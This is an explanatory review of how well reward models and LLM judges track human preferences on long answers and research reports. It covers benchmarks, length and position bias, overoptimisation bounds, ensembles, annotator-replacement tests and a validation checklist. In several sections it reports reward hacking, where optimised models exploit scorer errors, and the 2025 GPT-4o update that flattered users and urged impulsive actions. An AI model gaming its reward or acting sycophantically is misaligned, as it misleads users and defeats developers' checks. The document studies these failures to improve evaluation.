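In two benchmarks from 2026, the best reward models picked the answer labelled best out of four long answers about three quarters of the time, and one generative judge matched the labels on 92% of pairs of research reports. But language models supplied most of those labels. In three studies where people compared long answers or reports, the best scorers agreed with the people's choices only 66% to 70% of the time.

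### Picking the best of four long answers

*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests more than 20 reward models on five tasks: answering questions, answering from retrieved documents, chat, writing and mathematical reasoning. In the first four tasks, each question comes with one answer labelled best and three labelled worse, and a reward model gets credit only if it ranks the best answer above all three. The reasoning task pairs a correct solution with an incorrect one. Guessing would score 25% on the first four tasks, 50% on reasoning and 32% overall. Every answer has at least 200 tokens (word fragments), and many have thousands.

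The table shows some of the results. The Skywork models and Llama 3.1 70B RM are classifier reward models, and the others are generative judges.

| Model | Overall | Question answering | Retrieved documents | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 3B | 74.9% | 87.5% | 57.3% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74.6% | 58.0% | 70.6% | 78.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 74.4% | 57.1% | 71.9% | 80.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B RM | 74.4% | 59.7% | 77.5% | 72.3% |
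| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.6% | 58.0% | 60.4% | 90.2% |
| Skywork-V2 8B | 71.5% | 85.9% | 57.7% | 71.7% |

The standard error of the overall score is about 1.1 points, so the top five are effectively tied. A classifier with only 3 billion parameters did as well as GPT-4.1. The generative judges' clearest advantage is in reasoning, where they can work through a solution before giving a verdict.

The two Skywork-V2 models scored 86% to 88% on question answering, while the other models listed scored between 46% and 61%. With 227 questions, chance can't explain that gap, but a mistake in the published table might. Weighting each task by its number of questions reproduces the other models' overall scores in the table above, but for the Skywork-V2 models it gives 75.5% and 72.9% instead of the published 74.9% and 71.5%. These two models also scored unusually low on tasks with retrieved documents.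 If their scores in those two columns were swapped by mistake, their question-answering scores would be 57% to 58%, within the other models' range, though the overall scores would still not match. Another of the paper's tables gives Claude Opus 4 an overall score below all five of its task scores, which is impossible for an average. Until someone reruns the test, the Skywork-V2 results are weak evidence that small classifiers are good at judging long explanations.

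Generative judges did much worse when they scored each answer separately instead of seeing all four together. GPT-4.1 fell from 74.6% to 53.1% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 73.6% to 40.8%. They often gave several answers the same score, and Huang and colleagues counted a tie as a failure. Small judges fine-tuned to compare pairs often couldn't do the best-of-four task, and one 8-billion-parameter judge failed to give a valid verdict on 69% of the questions.

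### Do reward models notice a single error?

Huang and colleagues also planted errors in long answers. Gemini 2.5 wrote answers to 100 prompts at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The team then inserted a false or harmful statement into one copy of an answer, and a true or harmless one at the same place in another copy. A reward model passes if it prefers the copy without the error. Answers received one insertion for every 1,000 tokens, or 36 per prompt across the eight lengths for each kind of error. This matches the paper's total of 7,200 pairs if each pair contains a single error.

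GPT-4o became less accurate as answers got longer, and it missed more errors in the middle of an answer than at the beginning or end. An older 8-billion-parameter Skywork classifier handled long answers better, but it caught errors near the end more often than earlier ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that training causes this, because the two texts in a training pair start with the same question and differ only later. Another possible reason is that these classifiers usually compute the score at the last token, so nearby text may influence it more.

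The test included only one model of each type, so other classifiers and generative judges may behave differently. If other classifiers share the pattern, best-of-n sampling could select research reports with errors in the opening summary, which often contains the main conclusions and is where readers are most likely to see the errors.

Huang and colleagues split 30,000 training pairs into four groups by length and trained separate models on each group. Classifiers did about equally well whichever group they were trained on, but generative judges tended to do better after training on longer texts.

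### Research reports of similar length

In *DeepResearch RewardBench*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on 866 research reports from commercial research agents and from language models with web search. The reports form 160 pairs, 138 groups of three and 33 groups of four. The reports in each group answer the same question, and their lengths were supposed to differ by no more than 10% after the team removed web addresses. The table shows how often some of the models chose the report labelled best.

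| Model | Two reports | Three reports | Four reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91.9% | 60.1% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.9% | 91.3% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 80.6% | 83.3% | 87.9% |
| Skywork-V2 8B | 68.1% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B RM | 66.3% | 69.6% | 72.7% |
| Skywork-V2 3B | 64.4% | 65.2% | 66.7% |

No classifier scored above 68.1% on pairs, while most generative judges scored between 75% and 92%. The results for four reports have standard errors of 6 to 9 points, so small differences there mean little.

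GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 91.9% on pairs to 60.1% on groups of three, a larger drop than adding a third report would normally cause. If it judged each pair within a group as reliably as it judged separate pairs, the best report would lose to each rival about 8% of the time, and so would beat both at least 84% of the time. The groups of three don't seem to be harder, since the classifiers, which score each report separately, did about as well on them as on pairs. The most likely cause is that GPT-4.1 handles three long reports in one prompt badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 didn't have this problem, so it isn't common to all generative judges.

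Generative judges also lost their advantage when they scored each report separately, which lowered their accuracy on pairs by an average of 24.8 points. The non-thinking version of Qwen3 fell to 52.5% and DeepSeek-V3 to 50.6%, well below the best classifiers. They gave many reports a score of 80 or 85, which produced ties.

This matters for best-of-n, because a developer can't put 64 reports in one prompt. With a classifier, the developer needs only 64 separate scores. With a judge that compares pairs, the developer could run a knockout tournament of 63 comparisons, in which the best report must win six rounds. Even if the judge were 92% accurate in each round, the best report would win the tournament only about 60% of the time. Rating each report from comparisons with several others would be more reliable but would need more comparisons.

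### Why do classifiers do worse on research reports?

Length is one possible reason. In the question-answering part of Long-form RewardBench, the answers labelled best averaged 1,463 tokens and the others averaged 1,013. A classifier that favors long answers would benefit from that difference, but would have no such advantage on reports of equal length. Neither paper reports how often the longest answer was the one labelled best, which would have been an easy way to check.

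The length matching in DeepResearch RewardBench may also be incomplete. One of the paper's examples compares a 6.2-kilobyte report with a 27-kilobyte one, which is hard to reconcile with a 10% limit on length differences unless most of the longer file was web addresses.

The choice of which models' answers to compare probably matters too. Huang and colleagues found that many of the answers labelled best came from large proprietary models and most of the others from smaller ones, so a classifier could do well by recognising a strong model's style. Liu and colleagues instead kept only groups in which the highest and lowest scores were within 10 points out of 100 for one source of questions and within 30 for the other. Similar systems are harder to tell apart, as in the earlier study of expert disagreement over research reports.

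Classifiers may also lack relevant training, since most learned from chat answers. If so, training them on comparisons of research reports should help.

Generative judges also produced the labels, so their advantage may come from tastes that models share and people don't, rather than from their ability to reason about a report.

### Where the labels came from

For every task except reasoning, GPT-4o wrote a list of weighted criteria for each question and scored the answers against them. Huang and colleagues then picked one answer at random to serve as the best, along with three that had scored lower. They kept the group only if Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed that the chosen answer clearly beat each of the others. The paper describes no human check of these labels. For reasoning, the team checked whether the solutions were correct.

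GPT-4o's results show how much these labels depend on the procedure. Its scores helped produce the labels, but when it chose among four answers without the criteria, it picked the one labelled best on only 46.5% of the question-answering items.

DeepResearch RewardBench took its questions and scoring methods from two existing benchmarks. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro marks a report and a reference report on comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability, and the final score is

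score = report's marks / (report's marks + reference's marks)

In the other, experts wrote a list of weighted points for each question, and OpenAI's o3-mini checks which points a report covers. A report's score is the weight of the points it covers divided by the total weight.

Three annotators, who all had or were studying for doctorates, then ranked the reports in each group. They agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussion, and the team discarded groups where the annotators still disagreed. This is a much more serious check than the first benchmark had, but the annotators also based their comparisons on the rubrics, so they could more easily catch a rubric that was badly applied than one that missed what readers want.

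Liu and colleagues acknowledge that testing language models on labels from language models risks circularity, and they point out that they tested neither of the two main scoring models. But Gemini 2.5 Flash belongs to the same family as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-4.1 had helped with early scoring for some of the questions. That help may have raised GPT-4.1's results, although it doesn't explain why the model did well only on pairs.

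#### Mistakes or different priorities?

Liu and colleagues analysed 52 cases in which at least two of three generative judges disagreed with the label. In 63.5% of them, the judges used different criteria from the rubric. Three other causes accounted for four cases each: gaps in the judges' knowledge, overlooking missing or invented sources, and mistaking length or structure for quality.

In one case, the question was whether small language models learn better by reinforcement learning or by distillation, meaning imitation of a larger model. The rubric gave extra weight to explaining why distillation works better. The report labelled best scored 10 out of 18 on the rubric, and the other scored 6. All three judges preferred the other report, as many readers might. It cited more recent research, gave concrete results and used 32 different sources, while the report labelled best repeatedly cited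 the same two.

In other cases, the judges were clearly wrong. Two judges called a Chinese film's box-office figure fabricated because they didn't know the film and misread the Chinese unit *yi*, which means 100 million, as a billion. The other report gave the same figure, and neither judge objected to it there.

### What happens with human labels?

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* used labels from 16 experts. The two reports in each pair were the best of several candidates, so they were hard to tell apart. On the test pairs, GPT-5 matched the experts' majority verdict 59.9% of the time when it compared the reports directly. A fixed rubric written by people matched the verdict 48.8% of the time, which is no better than chance.

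The team then trained a language model to write a separate rubric for each question. During training, a judge applied each rubric to two reports that experts had compared. The model received a reward of +1 if the rubric scored the preferred report higher and −1 if it didn't. It also received a reward for the rubric's quality, as scored by a language model, and lost a point if the rubric's format was invalid. Rubrics from the trained model matched the experts on 65.7% of test pairs, compared with 60.8% for rubrics that GPT-5 wrote without such training. With about 565 test pairs, each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain.

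GPT-4.1's 91.9% and GPT-5's 59.9% are not directly comparable, because the reports and the difficulty of the pairs differ. But by the earlier estimate, a perfect predictor would match the experts' majority verdict about 92% of the time, so noise in their verdicts can't explain most of the gap.

#### A million preferences, mostly from votes

*LFQA-HP-1M* is much larger, with 1.3 million preferences covering 300,000 questions. Most are inferred from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, where an answer is assumed to be preferred over another if it was posted later but has a higher score. The rest come from Chatbot Arena and earlier evaluations of long answers, including comparisons by experts.

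The paper rates answers on nine features: specificity, grammar, fluency, completeness, coherence, relevance, conciseness, use of examples and factuality. It then fits a logistic regression, which weights the differences between two answers' ratings, adds them up and converts the total to a probability that people prefer one answer to the other. This model matched human choices on 68.3% of test pairs. GPT-4o matched them on 69.4%, or 69.8% when the prompt defined the nine features. With at most about 1,400 test pairs, chance could easily explain these differences.

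The linear model lets people see what drives each prediction, but it can't replace a language model because language models supply several of its features, including the two with the largest weights. Coherence has a weight of 0.59, completeness 0.41 and factuality only 0.05. If the weights apply to scales from 1 to 5, an answer with a one-point lead in coherence has a predicted 64% chance of being preferred, all else equal, while a four-point lead in factuality, the largest possible, raises the chance to only 55%. Factuality's weight may be low because voters rarely check facts, or because errors in the automatic factuality score make it too small.

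Relevance has a negative weight (−0.31), which the paper attributes to long answers that score well on relevance but that people dislike. Overlap between the features could also explain it. If coherent answers are usually relevant too, the weight measures only what relevance adds among equally coherent answers, and it can be negative even if people like relevant answers.

#### An earlier warning about votes

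Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, found that votes can be a poor source of training data. They trained a 220-million-parameter reward model on Stack Exchange votes and tested it on answers that language models wrote to 500 difficult research questions. It matched people's choices only 38.3% of the time, worse than guessing. Votes also depend on an answer's position on the page and on how popular it already is.

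The team then added pairs constructed so that one answer should be better. For example, an answer written with relevant search results should beat one written without them, as should an answer to the right question over an answer to a related one. Other pairs contained deliberately falsified facts. With these pairs added, the same small model matched human preferences 66.8% of the time, compared with 65.4% for GPT-4. But GPT-4 rated 8.9% of pairs as ties. If the paper counted ties as misses, giving half credit for them would put GPT-4 ahead, at about 70%.

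The small model did much worse on WebGPT's comparisons, which it had not trained on. It matched 58.1% of the human choices, compared with 56.7% for always choosing the longer answer. A reward model that agrees well with one set of human labels may therefore do poorly on another.

### Length bias

A scorer has a length bias if it favours longer answers more than people do. People often have good reasons to prefer longer answers. In WebGPT's comparisons, the preferred answers averaged 137 words and the rejected ones 127.

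Stiennon and colleagues measured the bias in their summarisation reward models by having labellers improve summaries with the smallest possible edits. Other people preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time, and the larger reward model preferred it 82.8% of the time. But when the edit made the summary shorter, people preferred it 76.4% of the time and the reward model only 62.6%, a much larger bias than the overall averages show.

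They also estimated how much length contributed to people's preference for their best model. They fitted a logistic regression to the human comparisons, using the identities of the two systems and the log of the ratio of their summaries' lengths. They then set the log ratio to zero to estimate the preference rate for summaries of equal length. This adjustment lowered the estimated preference for the model's summaries over the human references by about 5 points, to roughly 65%. The same method would work for comparing best-of-n answers with behaviour-cloned ones.

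Generative judges can have a length bias too. On the test pairs from *LFQA-HP-1M*, GPT-4o disagreed with people 419 times. In 248 of these cases it chose the longer answer when people chose the shorter one, and in 171 it did the opposite. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a similar imbalance (248 against 184), while Llama 4's was small enough to be due to chance (232 against 199). These counts suggest a bias but don't prove one, because even an unbiased judge would make more mistakes in favour of longer answers if people chose the shorter answer in most of the pairs. A fairer test would compare the error rate on pairs where people chose the shorter answer with the rate on pairs where they chose the longer one.

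#### How selection increases length

Even a modest length bias can have a large effect under best-of-n. Suppose a reward model's score equals quality plus half the length, where quality and length are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. It would still rank 85% of random pairs correctly by quality. The table shows the average quality and length of the answers it selects, in standard deviations above the average for a single answer.

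| n | Quality with an unbiased score | Quality with the biased score | Extra length with the biased score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.58 | 0.79 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 2.10 | 1.05 |

At n = 64, the bias removes only about a tenth of the gain in quality, but the selected answers are more than one standard deviation longer. If people disliked the extra length, the true loss would be larger. This is also a reason to report the length of selected answers alongside their preference rate.

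### The order of the answers

A generative judge that reads several answers in one prompt may favour answers in one position. In DeepResearch RewardBench, reordering the reports changed accuracy by up to 7 points. Swapping the two answers in each pair had a smaller effect in *LFQA-HP-1M*, where accuracy fell by 2.0 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.7 for Llama 4, and rose by 0.5 for GPT-4o.

The change in a judge's accuracy when two answers swap places can greatly understate its position bias. If people preferred each position equally often, a judge that always chose the first answer would score about 50% in both orders, even though every swap would change which answer it chose. The share of verdicts that change is a better measure. Developers can reduce position bias by running each comparison in both orders and counting a changed verdict as a tie.

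Generative judges can also contradict themselves by preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. This happened in 4.7% of the tests for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A judge choosing at random would produce such cycles at least a quarter of the time. These cycles make the winner of a knockout tournament depend on how the answers are paired.

Classifiers avoid both problems because they score each answer separately, so the order of the answers can't change the scores, and the scores always produce a consistent ranking. This is an advantage for best-of-n, even if a generative judge is more accurate on single pairs.

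### Can developers remove length bias?

One way to reduce length bias is to retrain the reward model on pairs in which the longer answer isn't reliably the better one. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for classifiers that takes less compute. (A different team developed DeepResearch RewardBench.) The method changes only the final layer, which multiplies the language model's internal features h by weights w to get the score.

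The method has three steps:

1. Train a small network to recognise seven attributes in the reward model's features: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji use, confidence, hedging and agreement with the user.
2. For each attribute, find the direction C in which the features tend to change as the attribute increases.
3. Reduce the final layer's weight in that direction, using w′ = w − λ[(w·C)/(C·C)]C.

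The dot means multiplying two lists item by item and adding the results. λ controls how much of the direction is removed, from none at 0 to all of it at 1. The team chose λ separately for each attribute, limiting how much accuracy the reward model could lose on ordinary preference pairs. The edit can still remove useful information, because longer answers are often more complete and the length direction may capture some of that completeness.

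The team tested the method on 1,000 Arena comparisons in which people had preferred the shorter answer and the longer answer was at least 1.3 times as long, with at least as much formatting. Five reward models agreed with people on an average of 32.8% of these pairs before editing and 50.8% afterwards. With either of two forms of retraining, agreement reached only about 37%.

An average of 50.8% is still about as good as guessing. The test also contains no pairs where people preferred the longer answer, so a model that always chose the shorter one would score 100%. A complete test would include both kinds of pair and check that accuracy did not fall when people preferred the longer answer.

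Liu, Miao and colleagues then used the original and edited versions of a 7-billion-parameter reward model to choose among the same 16, 64 or 256 answers from two small language models. The edited version picked less verbose answers of similar quality, as the bell-curve example would predict. Reinforcement learning with the original reward model lengthened one language model's average answer from 274 to 331 words, while the edited version lengthened it only to 285.

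These gains may not be typical, because this reward model agreed with people least often on the 1,000 Arena pairs before editing (20.3%) and improved the most, to 56.1%. Claude Sonnet 5, not people, judged the quality and verbosity of the selected answers. A small study in which people compare answers chosen by the original and edited reward models would show whether readers prefer the shorter ones.

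## When can a reward model stand in for human judges?

A reward model can stand in for human judges when people have recently checked its predictions on the same kinds of question, with the same language model, and at the same optimisation pressure. Outside those conditions, mathematical guarantees are too weak to be much use unless the reward model is extremely accurate. Statistical tests for replacing human annotators don't solve this problem, because an automated judge can pass them and still get a preference rate badly wrong.

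### Why a small average error is not enough

Suppose a language model's answers are ordinary (quality 0) about 90% of the time, good (quality 1) 10% of the time, and fabricated (quality −1) once in 10,000 answers. The reward model scores ordinary and good answers correctly but gives fabricated ones a 5. Its average error is only 0.0006 points, so it would look perfect in almost any test on typical answers.

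Reinforcement learning could still make the answers much worse. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, study the ideal result of training with a KL penalty. The trained model gives each answer y with a probability proportional to

π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

where π₀ is the original model, r is the score and β is the strength of the penalty. The table applies this formula to the example.

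| Penalty (β) | KL divergence (nats) | Fabricated answers | Average quality | Average quality with a perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0.01% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.1% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 1.3% | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 57% | −0.38 | 0.45 |

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the loss from an imperfect reward model depends on e^(error/β). The fabricated answer's error is 6, so halving β from 1 to 0.5 raises this factor from about 400 to about 160,000.

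They also prove a guarantee. If the scores are bounded and training finds the ideal solution, the loss is at most

C × (standard deviation of true quality) × (root-mean-square error of the scores)

so a small enough error does ensure a good result. But C can be as large as e^(2M/β)/β, where M is the largest possible score. In the example, C could be 74 when β = 2, which allows a loss of 1.3 points when the real loss is about 0.001. When β = 0.5, C could be nearly a billion.

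Using the same theory, a developer can forecast the trained model's average rating before any training. A trusted judge rates a sample of the original model's answers, and the developer averages the ratings with weights of e^(r/β). This works well if the sample includes the answers that most affect this average. In the example, a sample of 1,000 answers has a 90% chance of containing no fabrications, in which case the forecast for β = 0.5 would be 0.45 instead of −0.38.

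A KL penalty doesn't always stop a language model from exploiting a reward model's errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail when those errors are heavy-tailed. The language model can then raise its average score without limit by producing a small share of answers that the reward model greatly overrates. This adds little KL divergence, and the answers are no better overall than the original model's. The reward models they measured seemed to have light-tailed errors, for which the penalty works, but they warn that future reward models may not.

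### When a proxy stops tracking the goal

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a score that correlates with the true goal across the original model's behaviour. Reward hacking happens when optimising the proxy produces a model that does worse on the true goal than the original.

One of their examples is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The goal is to reduce total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary traffic, higher speeds mean shorter commutes. But cars trained to maximise average speed learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, so that traffic already on the motorway moved freely while everyone behind them waited. The penalty for commuting time became 25 times as large. A reward model could fail in the same way if good answers usually have more references, the reward model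 learns to score references highly, and the model trained with it starts adding irrelevant ones.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the true gain:

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × [score gain − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)]

The gains are in standard deviations of the original model's answers, and ρ is the correlation between score and true quality on those answers. χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the optimised model has moved from the original, and it penalises large increases in an answer's probability more than KL divergence does. The result assumes that the optimised model never gives an answer the original model could not have given.

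For best-of-n, χ² is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). The table shows the correlation needed to guarantee any improvement if the scores are normally distributed. The last column gives the corresponding pairwise accuracy if true quality is also normally distributed.

| n | χ² | Score gain | Correlation needed | Matching accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 57% |
| 4 | 1.29 | 1.03 | 0.42 | 64% |
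| 16 | 7.26 | 1.77 | 0.76 | 77% |
| 64 | 31.3 | 2.34 | 0.91 | 86% |

A reward model below these levels may still improve answers, but the correlation alone can't rule out that it makes them worse. In the human studies described earlier, the best scorers agreed with people on 66% to 70% of pairs. Their true accuracy was probably higher because the labels were noisy, but most of them would still not qualify for a guarantee at n = 64.

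The theory suggests penalising χ² divergence instead of KL divergence. In a language model experiment where a larger reward model stood in for human judges, the original model scored 16.4. Training without a penalty lowered this to 9.2, while training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.8 and with a χ² penalty to 16.9. Having a penalty mattered much more than which kind it was. The team chose not to train directly on the larger reward model because they found that enough optimisation could exploit it too.

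### Do ensembles help?

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, in the hope that the models make different mistakes. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data and compared three ways of combining their scores: the mean, the lowest, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

Suppose the five models score one answer 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all give another answer 2.5. The first answer has the higher mean (3 against 2.5) because of one high score, but the second has the higher minimum (2.5 against 2). The second also scores higher under the third method (2.5 against 1) if that method subtracts half the variance from the mean.

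Coste and colleagues tested these methods with a simulated judge, as in the earlier work on scaling laws, and reversed a quarter of the training labels to imitate human disagreement. Best-of-n with the mean score still led to overoptimisation, but the two more cautious methods showed none up to n = 12,500. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods prevented overoptimisation only with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably reduced the quality of the answers.

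These five reward models shared a pretrained base and differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles work better when their models are pretrained separately. They used best-of-n to select summaries and had a larger reward model compare them with the original model's summaries. The selected summaries won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared a base, and 90% with an ensemble of separately pretrained models.

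Even when the reward models in an ensemble were pretrained separately, they shared some mistakes. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the answers contained lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. In another task, summaries doubled in length. All the models in the ensemble favoured these changes, so looking for disagreement among them would not have revealed the problem.

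If k reward models have equally large errors with a correlation of c, averaging them leaves a fraction c + (1 − c)/k of the error variance. With a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models leaves 60% of the variance, and adding more can't reduce it below 50%. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a similar result for training. As an ensemble grows, the trained model approaches the one that the members' average score would produce, so it keeps any bias the members share.

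Shared errors also affect grading. Eisenstein and colleagues used two graders: a larger reward model trained on the same preferences as the ensemble, and PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on them. PaLM 2's grades showed more overoptimisation after reinforcement learning than the larger reward model's did. A validation reward model should therefore be trained on different comparisons and, unlike WebGPT's, have a different pretrained base.

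### What happens when the questions change?

A reward model can also fail without optimisation if the questions or the labellers' standards change. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others with the same broad aim. The table shows the accuracy of reward models built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for three helpfulness datasets.

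| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

The first reward model was right on 79% of new HelpSteer3 pairs but only 61% of Anthropic's pairs, so a developer who tested it only on HelpSteer3 would overestimate its accuracy on Anthropic's pairs.

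Improvements on one dataset can also fail to transfer to another. Replacing a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen reward model with an 8-billion-parameter one raised accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 75.7% to 79.2%, but on Anthropic Helpful the larger model did no better (58.4%, against 59.4% for the smaller one).

Le and colleagues mainly studied training a large reward model on labels from a smaller one. In one test of harmlessness, the large Llama model beat the smaller one by 3.1 points on familiar data but did no better on a dataset called RAIL. The researchers reduced such failures by keeping the large model's internal features close to their pretrained values. On unfamiliar datasets, their method fell 5.5 points short of a model trained on the matching dataset, compared with 6.4 points for ordinary training. Large models trained on a dataset's original labels instead of the smaller model's still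 fell 5.2 points short, so most of the loss came from the change of dataset rather than the smaller model's mistakes.

The datasets differ in several ways, and the study can't separate the effects of those differences. Preferred answers average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful, and UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4 instead of people. Still, the results are a good reason not to validate a reward model only on short chat replies if it will score research reports.

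### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

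The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. Before release, the combined model also did well in offline evaluations and in a trial with a few users. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because users seemed to like it.

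OpenAI initially believed that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, since people sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The case shows how a test can miss the same problem as the reward it is meant to check. The new signal rewarded answers that users liked, and the trial measured whether users liked the answers. More users in the trial would have made the result more precise without revealing the problem. A second reward model trained on similar ratings would probably have scored the update well too.

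The case is much weaker evidence about what caused the failure. OpenAI published no results from retraining the model without the user ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much those ratings contributed. It also didn't report reward scores or preference rates at different stages of training. The failure may therefore have come from the choice of rewards and their weights, rather than from optimizing too hard for a reward that was sound at first. The expert testers did notice something wrong, so the case doesn't show that human judgement is useless.

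### Tests for replacing human annotators

Researchers have proposed formal tests for deciding when a model can replace a person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare a model with each human annotator in turn. The test, known as the alt-test, has four steps:

1. Have at least three people label the same 50 to 100 items.
2. Set one person aside, and measure how often the model matches the others at least as well as that person does, and the reverse.
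3. Test whether the model is at least as good as that person, within a margin that allows for its lower cost.
4. Repeat for each person. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

On nine of ten datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. The dataset closest to judging long answers was MT-Bench, where three experts compared conversations with language models. In the main results, none of the six models succeeded against any of these experts. But failing the test doesn't prove that a judge is bad. Calderon and colleagues note that the test is hard to pass when annotators often disagree.

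The alt-test is impractical when each person labels only a few items, as often happens with preferences. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) therefore resamples the data many times, drawing three human labels for each item and replacing one with the model's. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The model passes if the replacement lowers alpha by no more than a tenth of the human disagreement (1 minus alpha), so if the human labels have an alpha of 0.40, the mixed labels need at least 0.34, with some allowance for sampling error.

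In simulations with 100 items, the test accepted 88% of models that were more accurate than the human annotators and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. On real data, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations, and in 95 when using each model's best prompt. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because a model that answers at random can pass when agreement is below 0.1. Agreement was below 0.2 in most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs.

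Both tests check whether a model can replace one of several annotators, not all of them. Suppose two systems are equally good, and each annotator matches the consensus on 84% of pairs, with mistakes that favour neither system. A model judge also matches the consensus on 84% of pairs, but all its mistakes favour the system with longer answers. Human labels would give that system a preference rate of 50%, while the judge's labels would give it 66%. Yet replacing one of three annotators with this judge would lower alpha only from 0.462 to 0.456, well within the margin of 0.054, so with enough items the judge would pass.

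A more cautious approach is to keep a small human-labelled sample and use it to correct the reward model's predictions. The table compares these options with the equivalence test for preference rates.

| Method | What it can justify | Human labels needed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alt-test | Replacing an annotator when the same people label many items | Three or more people, 50–100 items each | Mistakes that consistently favour one system |
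| AltRA-Test | Replacing an annotator when different people label different items | At least three labels on about 100 items | The same |
| Correction with a labelled sample | Reporting a corrected preference rate | A random sample of the pairs in question | Errors on pairs unlike the sample |
| Equivalence test | Using predicted preference rates | About 860 comparisons for a margin of ±5 points | Errors at higher optimisation pressure than tested |

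None of these methods can detect mistakes that the human labellers make too.

### A checking procedure

The evidence suggests running seven checks, each to guard against a different failure, before using a reward model instead of human judges to compare best-of-n answers with the original model's answers.

1. Set the tolerance, and decide whose judgement counts, before collecting any labels. Otherwise it is easy to decide afterwards that whatever gap appears is small enough.
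2. Hold out questions from training, and draw them from the intended use. This catches a reward model that does well only on familiar kinds of question.
3. Hold out labellers too. This catches a reward model that has learned the tastes of the few people who labelled most of its training data.
4. Grade the selected answers with a separately trained reward model, preferably built on a different pretrained base. This catches the selecting model's tendency to overrate its own choices. It is also cheap enough to run at every value of n.
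5. Collect human preferences at several levels of optimisation pressure, including the highest one planned. This catches overoptimisation and any errors that the two reward models share. Intermediate levels can show a gap starting to grow before it exceeds the tolerance.
6. At the highest level, have experts check a sample of answers for factual errors, sycophancy and other faults that readers may like or overlook. This catches mistakes that ordinary preference labels would reward.
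7. Repeat the checks when the language model, the reward signals or the kinds of question change. Test the final combination, since changes that look harmless separately may not be harmless together.

The human comparisons in step 5 are likely to take the most work. Suppose a developer tests n = 4, 16 and 64 with a tolerance of 5 points. With 860 comparisons at each level, an accurate reward model has an 80% chance of passing each test but only about a 51% chance of passing all three. Raising the overall chance to 80% takes about 1,200 comparisons per level, or 600 hours of work in total at WebGPT's pace.

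If the reward model passes at n = 16 but not at n = 64, the developer can limit n to 16, or retrain the reward model on comparisons of best-of-64 answers and test it again. The new test needs fresh labels, because a developer who keeps adjusting a reward model until it passes on the same labels will eventually succeed by chance.
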